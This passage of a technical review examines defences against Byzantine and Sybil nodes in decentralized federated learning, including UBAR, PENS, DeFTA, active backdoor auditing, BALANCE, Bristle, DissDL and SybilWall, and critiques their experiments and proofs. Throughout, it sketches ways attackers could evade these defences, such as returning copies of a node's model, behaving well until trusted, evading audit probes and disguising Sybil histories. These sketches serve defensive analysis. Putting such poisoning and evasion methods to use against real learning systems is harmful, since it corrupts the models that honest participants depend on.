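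The sampler counts each identifier once, however often it arrives, as the history samples in Brahms do. Like Brahms, it therefore needs a separate way to limit Sybil identities, which Belal and colleagues leave out of their threat model.

Counting each identifier only once helps against the delayed attack that Mukam and colleagues used to defeat AUPE. The bound already assumes that a node knows every Byzantine identifier, so attackers gain nothing from waiting. The delay even helps the honest nodes, because their histories have time to fill.

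However, the equation has no term for nodes that leave. If half of the 270 honest nodes go offline and all 30 Byzantine ones stay, attackers make up 18% of the nodes still online.

Network size matters even more. With 300 nodes, a history soon lists almost every participant, and Belal and colleagues found that the Byzantine share of views came close to the fair share within about 20 rounds. Under the heaviest flood, the measured Byzantine share started at about 32%, while the bound was 62%. The time needed to fill a history grows in proportion to h/α. If 20 honest identifiers arrive per round, the bound for 10% Byzantine nodes takes 12 rounds to drop to 15% in a network of 300, and about 4,500 rounds in a network of 100,000. Large networks would have to exchange many more identifiers per round or start the sampler long before training.

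### Other studies that come close

No independent replication of GRANITE seems to have appeared, and Belal's publication list still gives it only as a preprint. Later studies have tested attacks on either peer discovery or models, but not both. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* combines well-chosen attacker positions with model poisoning, but on a fixed graph where nodes do not have to discover one another. Mukam and colleagues attack peer discovery and name decentralized learning as one of the applications at risk, but train no models.

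Hub-based learning would be an obvious next case to test. *HEAL* (2026) reports that its system reaches higher accuracy and converges faster than gossip learning and Epidemic Learning, and that it copes with nodes that crash or repeatedly leave and rejoin. But a crash is much milder than the hub capture that Legheraba and colleagues simulated. Running HEAL on a captured hub network would test both layers at once.

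## Training experiments with neighbours chosen by testing their models

A peer sampler chooses neighbours by their identifiers, without looking at their models. A node can also test the models it receives by measuring their loss on its own data. It then uses only the models with a low loss, and in some methods it later contacts only the peers that sent them. A random or sign-flipped model fails this test immediately, even when most of the node's neighbours are Byzantine and taking the median of their models would fail.

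### A loss test with five peers

Suppose a node has four honest peers, A to D, and one Byzantine peer, E. The node's own model has a loss of 0.90 on a sample of its data, and the node keeps every received model whose loss on that sample is 0.90 or lower.

| Peer | All honest data alike | D has different data | E sends a backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, kept | 0.82, kept | 0.82, kept |
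| B | 0.88, kept | 0.88, kept | 0.88, kept |
| C | 0.85, kept | 0.85, kept | 0.85, kept |
| D | 0.86, kept | 1.60, dropped | 1.60, dropped |
| E | 4.10, dropped | 4.10, dropped | 0.81, kept |

In the first case, E sends a sign-flipped model and the test works. In the second, D is still honest but has trained mostly on kinds of images that the node rarely sees. D's model does badly on the node's data, so the node drops D, even though D is the peer that could have taught it most about those images. In the third, E trains a good model and adds a backdoor. No image in the node's data carries the trigger, so the backdoor does not raise the loss, and the node includes E while still excluding D.

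### UBAR: a shortlist by distance, then a test

*Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents UBAR, in which each node shortlists the neighbours' models closest to its own, then keeps those that pass a loss test. The share of neighbours it shortlists, ρ, is its estimate of the share that are honest. The node averages the models it kept, mixes the result with its own model and takes a gradient step.

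The shortlist saves computation because the node tests fewer models. The loss test catches crafted models that are close enough to honest ones to pass a distance check.

Guo and colleagues trained 30 honest nodes on MNIST or CIFAR-10, using a random graph that linked each pair with probability 0.4. They then added Byzantine nodes until these made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the network, and set ρ to 0.4. The attackers sent random models, reversed the signs of their parameters, or used the honest models to craft a harmful one that was hard to tell from them. UBAR trained successfully in all 18 combinations of data, attack and Byzantine share. With half the nodes Byzantine, versions of Krum, the median and two related rules all failed against sign reversal and the crafted models. The paper gives accuracy in plots rather than tables, and plots the worst honest node, so a failure at even one honest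 node would be visible.

Krum and the median are designed for an honest majority, so their failure with 50% Byzantine nodes is unsurprising. The crafted attack also defeated the median and a trimmed-mean method on CIFAR-10 with only 10% Byzantine nodes, which is better evidence for the loss test.

Guo and colleagues claim that UBAR withstands any number of Byzantine nodes, but they support this only with experiments. The one result they prove about UBAR concerns its running time. The sandtrap attack described above, in which a Byzantine node sends a node's own model back to it, shows why the claim is too broad. The copy is at distance zero from the node's model and has the same loss, so it passes both checks. Guo and colleagues did not test this attack. In their experiment with 50% Byzantine nodes, an honest node had about 12 honest and 12 Byzantine neighbours and shortlisted nine or ten.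 If all the Byzantine neighbours sent copies, they would fill the shortlist in every round, and the node would learn only from its own data.

The node also needs a value for ρ. If it has none, Guo and colleagues suggest that it shortlist a single neighbour, but then one attacker with a copy can fill the shortlist. They also assume that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution, and leave the case where distributions differ to future work.

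### PENS: finding peers with similar data

Performance-based neighbour selection (PENS) deliberately drops peers whose data differs from a node's own. Onoszko, Karlsson and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized federated learning of deep neural networks on non-iid data*, designed it to give each node a model suited to its own data, not to defend against attackers.

For 200 rounds, nodes push their models to random peers. Once a node has received ten models, it computes their losses on its own training data, merges the two with the lowest losses and trains the result. After the 200 rounds, each node takes as permanent neighbours the peers whose models it merged more often than random selection would predict. It then averages only their models for up to 333 more rounds, without testing them.

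The main experiment had 100 nodes with 400 CIFAR-10 training images each. Half the nodes held upright images and half held images turned upside down. The table gives averages over four runs without attackers.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each node trains alone | 33.4% |
| Random peers | 54.7% |
| PENS | 57.8% |
| Only peers known to have the same rotation | 58.1% |

PENS therefore gained nearly all the benefit that perfect knowledge of the groups would have brought. Almost all the permanent neighbours it chose were suitable, although it missed suitable peers more often than it chose unsuitable ones. Chance explains some of these misses. In 200 rounds, a node would merge each peer's model about four times if it selected peers at random, and each suitable peer's model about eight times on average if it had a perfect test. Even with a perfect test, it would merge about 9% of suitable peers'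 models four times or fewer, so those peers would fail to qualify.

Sorting honest nodes into groups can help an attacker. If ten Byzantine nodes joined this network, they would make up 9% of it. But by sending each node a model that fits that node's rotation, they could make up ten of the 60 candidates in each group, or 17%.

The push protocol also lets a Byzantine node fill a whole batch by sending ten models before any honest model arrives. PENS ranks models against one another and always selects two, however bad they all are, so the node takes both places. It also raises its own count and becomes a permanent neighbour. Accepting one model per sender would stop a single node from doing this, but not ten nodes working together. Pulling models from random peers, as in El Mrini and colleagues' method, would make the attack much harder.

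Selection can also go wrong without an attacker. Onoszko and colleagues found that if a node keeps too few of the models it samples, it may choose the same few peers every time and miss others with the same data. In *Towards Effective Clustered Federated Learning*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2022) argue that PENS can pick unsuitable neighbours, and propose another method that can compare the directions of models' updates instead of their losses.

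### DeFTA: learning whom to trust

DeFTA, introduced by Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *DeFTA*, doesn't test each model separately. A node gives every peer a confidence score, which starts at zero. In each round it samples some peers, averages their models, trains the result and checks how its own training loss has changed. It then updates the score cⱼ of each sampled peer j:

cⱼ ← cⱼ − pⱼ · (new loss − previous loss)

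Here pⱼ is the weight that peer j's model had in the average. The node uses the scores to choose which peers to sample next. It divides positive scores by five, leaves negative ones unchanged, and samples each peer with probability proportional to the exponential of the result. A negative score therefore lowers a peer's chance of selection by a larger factor than a positive score of the same size raises it.

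Suppose a node has four peers, A to D, and samples two per round with equal weight. D is Byzantine. In one round the node samples A and D, and its loss rises from 0.9 to 1.3, so each peer's score falls by 0.2. In the next round it samples A and B, and the loss falls to 0.8, so each of their scores rises by 0.25. The scores are now 0.05 for A, 0.25 for B, 0 for C and −0.2 for D. D's share of the selection probability has fallen only from 25% to 21%. Because the sampled peers split each change in loss equally, the node needs many rounds to identify the harmful peer.

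Zhou and colleagues add a safeguard in case the new model is unusable, for instance because it contains infinite values. The node then restores a backup and treats the rise in loss as infinite. Taken literally, this rule permanently excludes every peer sampled in that round. An attacker could therefore get itself excluded in order to remove an honest peer sampled in the same round.

The main robustness test had 20 normal nodes and up to 40 attackers. Each normal node had about four peers and sampled two of them per round. The nodes' data differed. The table gives accuracy after 100 rounds, with the paper's ± figures for the hardest case.

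| Data and model | No attackers | 5 attackers (20%) | 20 attackers (50%) | 40 attackers (67%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 97.2% | 96.9% | 95.0% | 91.0% ± 19.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network | 88.3% | 87.8% | 88.3% | 80.2% ± 16.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 61.7% | 65.0% | 64.4% | 50.9% ± 18.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 64.9% | 60.1% | 58.7% | 43.4% ± 22.1 |

Without the trust scores, a single attacker reduced accuracy on these tasks to about 10%, the level of guessing. The scores clearly help, but the claim that even 40 attackers cannot disturb training does not fit the last column. If the ± figures measure the spread between nodes, the MNIST result is roughly what 19 nodes at 95% and one at 10% would give. Some normal nodes may have had only attackers as peers. This would be true of about one in five if each node's four peers were drawn at random from the other 59.

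More importantly, the attackers sent the global model with random noise added. This attack is weak because the noise raises the victim's loss, which is the signal DeFTA uses to detect attackers. The result therefore supports a claim about broken or crudely malicious peers, but doesn't show that DeFTA tolerates over 66% malicious peers if they adapt to the scores. An attacker whose model lowers the victim's loss while carrying a backdoor would receive a higher confidence score.

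The scores also lower accuracy when there is no attacker. On CIFAR-10 with the VGG model and eight nodes, DeFTA reached 78.1%, compared with 78.7% for federated learning in which the server sampled two nodes per round. With 20 nodes, whose data differed more, the figures were 64.9% and 73.9%. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this gap to nodes wrongly cutting off honest peers. Their remedy is for nodes to look for peers with similar data, either by using prior knowledge or by trying new peers whenever they drop a connection. However, each replacement gives an attacker another chance to be picked.

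### Behaving well until trusted

Guo and colleagues object to any defence that relies on a peer's history, because an attacker can behave well for most of training and send harmful models only in the last few rounds. UBAR keeps no record of peers' past behaviour, so a Byzantine model must pass the test each time.

PENS is the most exposed to this attack. An attacker that sends good models for 200 rounds can become a permanent neighbour, and the node then averages the attacker's models without testing them. The attacker could then use the state-override attack described above to replace the node's model in one round.

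DeFTA keeps updating its scores, and past good behaviour gives an attacker little protection. If the weights of the sampled peers add up to one in each round, the peers' total net gain in confidence equals the total fall in the node's loss. A classifier that starts by guessing among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, so four peers can gain an average of less than 0.6 each. One harmful round can cancel that gain. But the score changes only after the node has used the harmful model, which is too late if the attacker acts in the final round. The backup helps only if the node detects the damage.

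### Small datasets and the cost of testing

A loss measured on a few images depends partly on which images are chosen. Suppose one model's true average loss is 0.05 lower than another's, and the difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 across images. A node with 100 test images would rank the two models in the wrong order about 16% of the time. This would fall to about 5% with the 256-image batch that Guo and colleagues used, and to about 2% with 400 images. An attacker can exploit close rankings by starting from an average of several honest models, which usually has a lower loss than any one of them.

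Onoszko and colleagues varied the number of training images per node. With 100 images per node, the accuracy of PENS was closer to that of random selection than to that of selection with perfect knowledge of the groups. Its advantage over random selection grew with more data. They say this is because nodes with more data find the right peers. But they also report that the share of correct choices stayed very high for every amount of data, so noisy tests may not fully explain the result.

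The tests use training data, which causes another problem for UBAR. A node with few images may have nearly memorised them, so its own model has a very low loss on them and even good models from other nodes fail the comparison with it. PENS avoids this problem because it compares received models only with one another.

Testing neighbours' models also takes time. Guo and colleagues measured the average time per round on CIFAR-10 with 30 nodes. Training took about 0.05 seconds under every method, so the table shows only the time spent combining models.

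| Rule | Seconds to combine models |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.05 |
| Median | 0.26 |
| BRIDGE (trimmed mean) | 0.43 |
| UBAR | 0.55 |
| Krum | 4.36 |
| Bulyan (Krum with a median step) | 16.22 |

UBAR is much faster than the rules that compare every pair of models, but combining models with it still took over ten times as long as training. PENS, which has no shortlist, runs ten models on all 400 training images in each selection round. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model takes a third as much computation as training it, so this equals more than three passes of training. Li and colleagues also note that a device may not have its data available for extra computation. DeFTA avoids the extra passes by using the training loss, but this means it scores peers jointly rather than individually.

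### Backdoors that leave the loss unchanged

More data and computing time do not help a loss test find a backdoor. In the experiments by Syros and colleagues described above, models stayed accurate on clean images while the backdoor spread. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, measured the same problem under plain averaging. Stronger attacks made the backdoor work more often but left accuracy on clean data stable, so they conclude that validation on clean data cannot expose it.

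Their results support this more strongly for text than for images. In a network that sorted sentences from medical abstracts, accuracy was 71.5% with 10% malicious nodes and 71.1% with 30%. In a network that recognised traffic signs, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 78.7%, so a test on clean images might have detected some of the harm.

Pan and Tang propose active auditing, in which a node looks for signs of a backdoor by giving a model unusual inputs. They use three probes:

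- The entropy probe feeds the model meaningless inputs, such as random pixels or one word repeated many times. An honest model should be unsure and spread its probability over many classes, whereas a backdoored one may strongly favour the attacker's class. The score is the highest class probability times one minus the normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. With five equally likely classes it is 0. If one class has 96% and the others 1% each, it is 0.83.
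- The smoothing probe adds small random changes to the model's internal representation of an input and measures how much the output changes. It targets attackers who have trained their model to look unsure on meaningless inputs, since this should make its answers unstable.
- The kurtosis probe runs 16 clean examples and checks whether a few neurons respond far more strongly than the rest. A faint trigger can change the model's answer only through large weights, which should also show up on ordinary inputs.

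The auditing node compares each result with the median among the neighbours it audits. It divides each deviation by the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median) and adds the three values to get Z. The neighbour's reward for the round is e^(−Z), and its trust is a moving average of these rewards that starts at 0.5. The node uses only models from neighbours whose trust is above a threshold, 0.4 in the main tests. It chooses which neighbours to audit by sampling them according to trust, with a bonus for those it has rarely checked, so an honest peer can recover from a bad score.

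### Where to put the auditors

Only some nodes run audits, to save computation. Pan and Tang call these defence nodes and try to place them so that every other node has one as a neighbour. On a graph with hubs, they prefer nodes that have many links or lie on many short paths. On a graph where all nodes have the same number of links, they choose the nodes with the most neighbours not yet linked to a defence node. An ordinary node gives half the weight in its average to its own model, 45% to its defence neighbours and 5% to its other neighbours.

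Four of the 20 nodes audited their neighbours, and training lasted 15 rounds. The attackers disguised their updates to get past filters that check distance or direction. Each cell below shows clean accuracy followed by the backdoor's success rate, averaged over three runs with 30% malicious nodes. FLAME is an existing defence that groups updates to isolate suspicious ones.

| Task and graph | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | FLAME | Auditors placed at random | Auditors placed by design |
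|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, hubs | 71.1 / 59.4 | 71.5 / 46.1 | 62.1 / 12.1 | 69.1 / 28.8 | 70.7 / 9.9 |
| Abstracts, equal links | 70.3 / 75.4 | 72.2 / 40.3 | 62.3 / 7.1 | 70.1 / 26.9 | 68.8 / 19.3 |
| Traffic signs, hubs | 78.7 / 59.9 | 78.3 / 26.9 | 73.7 / 9.9 | 84.2 / 12.7 | 85.0 / 4.1 |
| Traffic signs, equal links | 79.4 / 72.6 | 78.8 / 22.1 | 72.8 / 13.7 | 85.8 / 11.1 | 85.7 / 5.0 |

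Auditing reduced the backdoor's success much more than the trimmed mean did, and lowered accuracy far less than FLAME did. However, the trimmed mean worked better against the backdoor on the abstracts task with 10% malicious nodes and equal links, where the backdoor succeeded 4.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% under auditing.

Placement mattered most on the graph with hubs. For traffic signs with equal links, auditors placed at random did slightly better at malicious shares of 10% and 20%, but the standard deviations were as large as the differences. The comparison also left out rules designed for decentralized learning, such as CS₊. This matters because the attackers' updates were not especially well hidden. In the traffic-sign test, the suggested limit on their length was six times the length of an honest update.

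### What the auditing theorem proves

Pan and Tang prove that the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most of the order of

1/√(nT) + 1/(T(1 − ρₙ)²) + qC²/(1 − ρₑ)².

Here n is the number of nodes, q is the malicious share and C limits how much a malicious node can add to its model per round. ρₙ measures how slowly honest information spreads, and ρₑ measures how strongly errors persist. The last term does not shrink with longer training. The bound reflects a trade-off, since an auditor that cuts off too many honest neighbours slows the spread of honest information and pushes ρₙ towards 1.

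The theorem takes as given the weights that nodes assign after auditing, so it does not prove that the probes detect backdoors. A small gradient on clean data also does not rule out a working backdoor. The theorem further requires ρₑ to be below 1. In the model, malicious nodes keep a weight of 1 − ε on their own parameters, where ε can be arbitrarily small. This makes ρₑ at least (1 − ε)(1 + ηL), where η is the learning rate and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. For a small enough ε this is above 1, so the theorem does not cover attackers that almost completely ignore their neighbours.

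Pan and Tang give a separate argument for the kurtosis probe. They show that the fainter the trigger's internal effect, the larger the fourth power of some neuron's response must be. But kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance, and large responses increase both. An attacker that spreads the backdoor over many neurons could therefore raise the responses without raising the kurtosis much.

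### Attackers who know about the audit

Pan and Tang argue that attackers cannot prepare for the probes because the defence nodes keep them secret. An attacker would have to make its model look unsure on every possible meaningless input, and the smoothing probe should then catch it. Pan and Tang did not test such an attacker. The probes in the experiments also vary too little to stay secret. Of the three kinds of image used for the entropy probe, only the random pixels change. An attacker could train on the other two, a checkerboard and a fixed shift in colour.

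The trust score also drops slowly after a node starts attacking. Suppose a node has earned a trust of 0.8 and each new reward counts for 10% of the average. If the node starts sending backdoored models and gets a reward of zero every time, its trust stays above 0.4 for six rounds, a large part of a 15-round run.

Honest peers can lose trust just by being compared with one another. By definition, at least half of the audited neighbours deviate by at least one median absolute deviation on each probe. Their reward is then at most e⁻¹, or about 0.37, which is below the threshold of 0.4 even if no peer is malicious. A slow moving average can hide this over 15 rounds, but in a longer run an auditor might stop using many of its honest neighbours.

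The comparison with the median also needs an honest majority. In the experiments, Pan and Tang kept malicious nodes below half of every defence node's neighbours, so they did not test an attacker that has filled a node's view with malicious peers. They also did not test a Byzantine node that acts as a defence node. On the graphs with equal links, nodes announce how many others they would cover, and the node with the highest number among its neighbours becomes a defence node. A node that lied about its number could therefore take that role and receive up to 45% of the weight at its ordinary neighbours.

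Like the loss tests, the probes become less reliable as honest nodes' data diverges. Pan and Tang accept that when the data differs enough, their method can no longer distinguish an unusual honest model from a malicious one.

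## Training experiments with neighbours chosen by distance between models

Several methods choose neighbours by the distance between models, because a node can compare two models' parameters much faster than it can test a model, and without the data a test requires. Defences against attackers usually keep the models closest to a node's own, on the assumption that harmful models lie far away. Methods for nodes with different data may instead look for distant models, because the nodes that trained them have probably seen data that the node lacks. Like loss tests, the defences can therefore drop the honest peers from whom a node could learn the most.

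### BALANCE: a limit that tightens during training

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, introduced BALANCE, which compares every received model with the node's own. In round t, node i accepts the half-finished model yⱼ if

‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ ≤ γ · e^(−κt/T) · ‖yᵢ‖.

Here T is the number of rounds, γ sets the starting limit and κ controls how fast it tightens. In the experiments γ was 0.3 and κ was 1, so the limit fell from 30% of the length of the node's own model to 11%. It tightens because honest models should move closer together as training converges. The node then mixes its own model with the average of those it accepted:

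xᵢ⁺ = a · yᵢ + (1 − a) · (average of the accepted models).

The experiments used a = 0.5. Unlike the trimmed mean or CS₊, BALANCE does not need an estimate of how many neighbours are bad. The formula does not cover a node that accepts no neighbours, but such a node would presumably keep its own model.

The limit applies to each round separately, so an attacker can stay within it and keep pushing. Suppose two of a node's ten accepted neighbours are Byzantine and always send models at the limit in the same direction. They push the node by 3% of its model's length in the first round and by 1.1% in the last, which adds up to about 38 times that length over 2,000 rounds. If all honest nodes receive the same push, only their local training opposes it, because they don't pull one another back.

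### What the guarantee covers

For losses that may have many minima, as in neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that the squared gradient at every honest node, averaged over T rounds, is at most

2(F₀ − F*)/(ηT) + 4Lησ² + 4(1 − a)γρψ/η.

F₀ is the loss at the start, and F* is the loss at a point where the gradient is zero. L limits how quickly the gradient can change, η is the learning rate, and σ² measures the noise from small batches. ρ and ψ are upper limits on the lengths of the gradient and the model. Only the first term shrinks with longer training. A similar result for strongly convex losses guarantees that each honest model gets close to the best solution.

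Fang and colleagues do not limit the number of Byzantine nodes in these theorems, but they assume that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution. A node with enough data could then find a good model alone. The bound is lowest for a node that ignores all its neighbours, since the last term disappears when γ is 0 or a is 1, so the theorem limits the harm from listening to neighbours but does not show that listening helps.

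The limit on harm is also very loose. In the MNIST experiments η was 0.0003, which makes the last term 2,000ρψ. The squared gradient can't exceed ρ² by assumption, so the theorem adds information only if ρ is more than 2,000 times ψ.

### How BALANCE performed

The evidence for BALANCE comes mainly from its experiments, which used five data sets. The standard MNIST test had 20 nodes, four of them Byzantine. Each node had ten neighbours, and typically 80% of its images were of one digit. In a harder version, each node had images of only three digits. The table gives the error rate of the worst honest node, first without an attack and then under the most harmful of seven attacks. Each result is an average over ten runs.

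| Rule | Mostly one digit, no attack | Worst attack | Three digits only, no attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10% | 91% | 10% | 91% |
| Median | 14% | 66% | 56% | 89% |
| Krum | 10% | 90% | 46% | 91% |
| UBAR | 14% | 90% | 42% | 91% |
| BALANCE | 10% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Nodes that trained alone had an error of up to 29% in the standard test, so BALANCE's nodes clearly learned from one another. Its result with three digits is more surprising, because a node that trains alone on only three of the ten digits should get about 70% of the test images wrong. Nodes must therefore have accepted models trained on other digits. Honest models probably stayed close because all nodes started from the same model and took small steps. The experiment shows that BALANCE can cope with very different data if the resulting models stay close together.

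Fang and colleagues report that BALANCE was also robust when nodes started from different models. But two independent random starting models would normally be about 1.4 times their own length apart. With a limit of 0.3 times that length, nodes would reject each other from the first round, so the starting models in this test may have been much closer together.

One of the seven attacks, Adapt, was designed against BALANCE. The attacker knew the rule and every honest model, and changed honest models slightly so that nodes would still accept them. On MNIST, Adapt raised the worst node's error only from 10% to 11%. When the distance limit was fixed at 30%, the error rose to 14%. A separate test with ALIE gives little evidence of robustness, because that attack raised the error only from 10% to 13% even under plain averaging.

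The tightening limit gives the least protection at the start, when attacks may do the most damage. When Fang and colleagues attacked the median for only half of the 2,000 rounds, the worst node's error was 55% after an attack in the first half and 38% after one in the second.

The original backdoor test was also easy for a distance filter. Under plain averaging, the backdoor worked every time, but the error on clean MNIST images rose to 90%, so the attack had ruined the models rather than hidden a trigger in working ones. BALANCE kept the backdoor's success rate at 1%. The backdoor attack in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, described above, did much better against BALANCE, even with attackers in the positions used in BALANCE's original evaluation. This suggests the attack's design matters as well as the attackers' placement.

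### Two honest groups and one attacker

A distance limit cannot always separate unusual honest models from harmful ones. Suppose, for example, that a model has two parameters. Three honest nodes in group A hold (8, 6), and three in group B hold (6, 8) because their data is different. Each node receives every other node's model. All six models have length 10, and the two groups are 2.83 apart.

A Byzantine node sends the model (10, 4) to the nodes in group A and its mirror image, (4, 10), to those in group B. The model (10, 4) is also 2.83 from group A's models, but in the direction away from group B. The table shows what happens to a node in group A under the BALANCE update with a = 0.5, leaving out local training.

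| Acceptance radius | Byzantine models | Models the node accepts | Its next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 2 from A, 3 from B | (7.40, 6.60) |
| 3 | one at (10, 4) | 2 from A, 3 from B, 1 Byzantine | (7.67, 6.33) |
| 3 | three at (10, 4) | 2 from A, 3 from B, 3 Byzantine | (8.00, 6.00) |
| 2 | none | 2 from A | (8.00, 6.00) |
| 2 | one at (9.4, 4.6) | 2 from A, 1 Byzantine | (8.23, 5.77) |

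With a radius of 3, the node learns from group B but also accepts the attacker, who cuts the node's movement towards B almost in half. Three attackers stop it. With a radius of 2, the node rejects group B, but an attacker that knows the radius moves close enough to be accepted. If it does the same to group B, the groups end the round 3.49 apart, further than before. A tight radius therefore keeps out honest nodes with different data more reliably than it keeps out an attacker.

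In this example, BALANCE would start with a radius of 3, which would drop below 2.83 after about 6% of the training rounds. If attackers kept the honest groups from moving closer together before then, the filter would cut every link between the groups and reduce the honest subgraph's algebraic connectivity to zero.

### Bristle: distance first, then a test for each class

*BRISTLE* (Verbraeken, 2021) measured distances between trained MNIST models and found one attacker's model between two honest ones. The closest and furthest models were more often malicious. Bristle therefore uses distance only to decide which models to test, and performance to decide how to use them.

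All nodes start with a network already trained on similar data. They train and exchange only the output layer and freeze the rest. An attacker can then change only the output layer, but every node has to trust whoever supplied the frozen layers.

A component called the prioritizer sorts the received output layers by distance from the node's own and divides them into three equal groups. If q is the exploration ratio, a number from 0 to 1, it takes these shares of its selection from the groups:

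- (1 − q)² from the nearest group
- 2q(1 − q) from the middle group
- q² from the furthest group

At the default q of 0.4, the shares are 36%, 48% and 16%, so distant models still get a chance.

A second component, the integrator, tests the selected layers on images the node held out from training. It gives each class a separate F1 score, whereas UBAR tests whole models. If a peer's model recognises threes better than the node's own but is worse at sevens, the node can use the peer's parameters for threes and ignore those for sevens. The integrator also gives the whole model a certainty score, the average F1 of its three best classes minus their standard deviation, and reduces the weight of models with a low score.

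A node can't test classes for which it has too few images, so it weights a peer's parameters for those classes by how well the peer's model does on the classes it can test. An attacker could exploit this by sending a good model with the parameters for eights and nines swapped. In the main experiment where peers had different data, each of the ten peers had four consecutive digits, and five had neither eights nor nines. Verbraeken acknowledges that the more weight a node gives to unfamiliar classes, the more harm such a model can do.

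Bristle withstood four attacks on MNIST when all nodes had similar data and half of them were malicious. When each node had images of only four digits, Bristle withstood the same attacks and was 2.3 times as accurate as the most resilient alternatives. It also stayed accurate when 70% of the nodes were malicious and trained on wrong labels. That attack changed the label of every image, so each node could detect it on the digits it had.

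These results are stronger evidence about the integrator than about the prioritizer. The prioritizer could pass on up to 30 models, but the default network had only ten peers, so it had little or nothing to remove. Its measured benefit was that computing time stopped growing once a node had more than 30 peers.

Bristle's frozen, pre-trained layers reduced both the data sent and the number of training rounds. Nodes sent about 300 kilobytes per round instead of 3 megabytes. Without attackers, they reached 90% accuracy in about 30 rounds instead of 180. These round counts are averages over all the rules tested, so any rule could gain as much from pre-trained layers.

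Verbraeken assumes that images of the same class are alike across nodes. If two nodes hold sevens written in different styles, a per-class test can reject an honest peer, just as a whole-model test can.

### DissDL: looking for different models

*Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning*, by Ioannou, Cox and Decouchant, presents DissDL, in which nodes prefer neighbours whose models differ from their own. Each node receives models from a fixed number of peers, so it always receives some in every round. Every five rounds, it adds one peer, preferably with a dissimilar model, and drops one with a similar model.

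DissDL measures the similarity of two models, s, by calculating the cosine of the angle between their parameters in each layer and averaging over the layers. The cosine is 1 if the parameters point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A node adds a peer with probability proportional to e^(−500s) and drops one with probability proportional to e^(500s). A peer with a similarity of 0.98 is therefore about 148 times as likely to be added as one with a similarity of 0.99.

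Nodes discover one another by gossip. A sender passes on its model, the identifiers of the peers it knows, and its similarity to each of them. If a node has never received peer z's model, it estimates its similarity to z by multiplying its similarity to the sender by the sender's reported similarity to z. It averages up to five recent estimates.

The main experiments had 16 nodes with very different shares of CIFAR-10 and ran for 8,000 rounds with five random seeds. The table gives the best accuracy each method reached.

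| How nodes get neighbours | 7 neighbours | 3 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random graph | 64.6% | 55.5% |
| New random peers every round (EL-Local) | 68.9% | 64.8% |
| DissDL | 69.6% | 66.2% |
| All other nodes | 69.9% | 69.9% |

DissDL needed about a quarter fewer rounds than EL-Local to reach EL-Local's best accuracy. But most of the improvement over a fixed graph comes from changing neighbours, not from how they are chosen. With three neighbours, changing them at random added 9.3 percentage points of accuracy, and DissDL added another 1.4.

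Even those 1.4 points may not come entirely from choosing dissimilar models. In EL-Local, each node pushes its model to three random peers, so a node receives no models in about 3.5% of rounds. DissDL avoids this by fixing the number of incoming models. Comparing DissDL with random pulling would show how much the preference for dissimilar models adds.

### An attacker that looks unusual

The experiments with DissDL included no attackers, and Ioannou and colleagues use "robustness" to mean coping with different data. The rule seems easy to attack, because a Byzantine node can get itself chosen by making its model look different. Even simply flipping the model's signs would work, because the flipped model's similarity to the original is −1, the lowest possible.

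A subtler attacker needs its models to be only slightly less similar to a node's model than the honest ones are. Suppose three of the 16 nodes are Byzantine, and a node that knows all the others starts with three honest neighbours. Its model has a similarity of 0.99 to every honest model and 0.98 to every Byzantine one. After three changes of neighbours, which take 15 rounds, there is about an 87% chance that all three of its neighbours are Byzantine. If it drew three peers at random, the chance would be about 0.2% in any given round.

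Pulling does not prevent this, because the attacker's own model influences which peers the receiver chooses. The attacker can also send false similarity reports that make its accomplices look unusual before the receiver has any of their models.

Ioannou and colleagues do not limit how many nodes may choose the same sender. They suggest adding a limit to spread the load, but a Byzantine node could ignore a limit on its own outgoing messages.

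### SybilWall: too much similarity as a warning

In *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) treat similarity between models as a sign of Sybil identities. They assume that an attacker lacks the resources to train a separate model for each identity, so its identities send nearly identical models. Their defence, SybilWall, compares neighbours' models with one another instead of with the node's own model. It adapts FoolsGold, an earlier defence for federated learning.

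In SybilWall, each node keeps a history, which is the sum of all the models it has sent so far. A node uses cosine similarity to compare each neighbour's history with every other history it has. The more similar a neighbour's history is to its closest match, the less weight the node gives that neighbour. The node leaves its own model out of the comparison and always gives it the maximum weight.

An attacker could avoid this test by linking each honest node to only one Sybil. SybilWall therefore makes nodes pass on histories from further away. In each round, a node sends every neighbour its own history and one other, usually from a nearby node. If a node receives a second Sybil's history this way, it can recognise the Sybil next to it. Each node signs its own history so that nobody can alter it on the way.

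Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall with 99 honest nodes on four image data sets. The attacker poisoned its training data to swap two labels or plant a backdoor. They report that attackers with fewer Sybils had more success, so SybilWall made creating many identities less useful. By default, the honest nodes had very different data. This favours SybilWall, because honest nodes with similar data would look like Sybils too.

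### How Sybils can look different

The assumption that Sybils look alike fails if the attacker disguises them. To save bandwidth, a SybilWall node sends only its history, and the receiver subtracts the previous history to recover the latest model. A Sybil could therefore disguise itself by starting its history from an arbitrary value, without changing the models that others recover.

For example, two Sybils might both send the model (1, 1) in every round. If one starts its history at (100, 0) and the other at (0, 100), their histories after ten rounds are (110, 10) and (10, 110), with a cosine similarity of only 0.18. Only a neighbour present from the first round could check the starting value, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe no such check.

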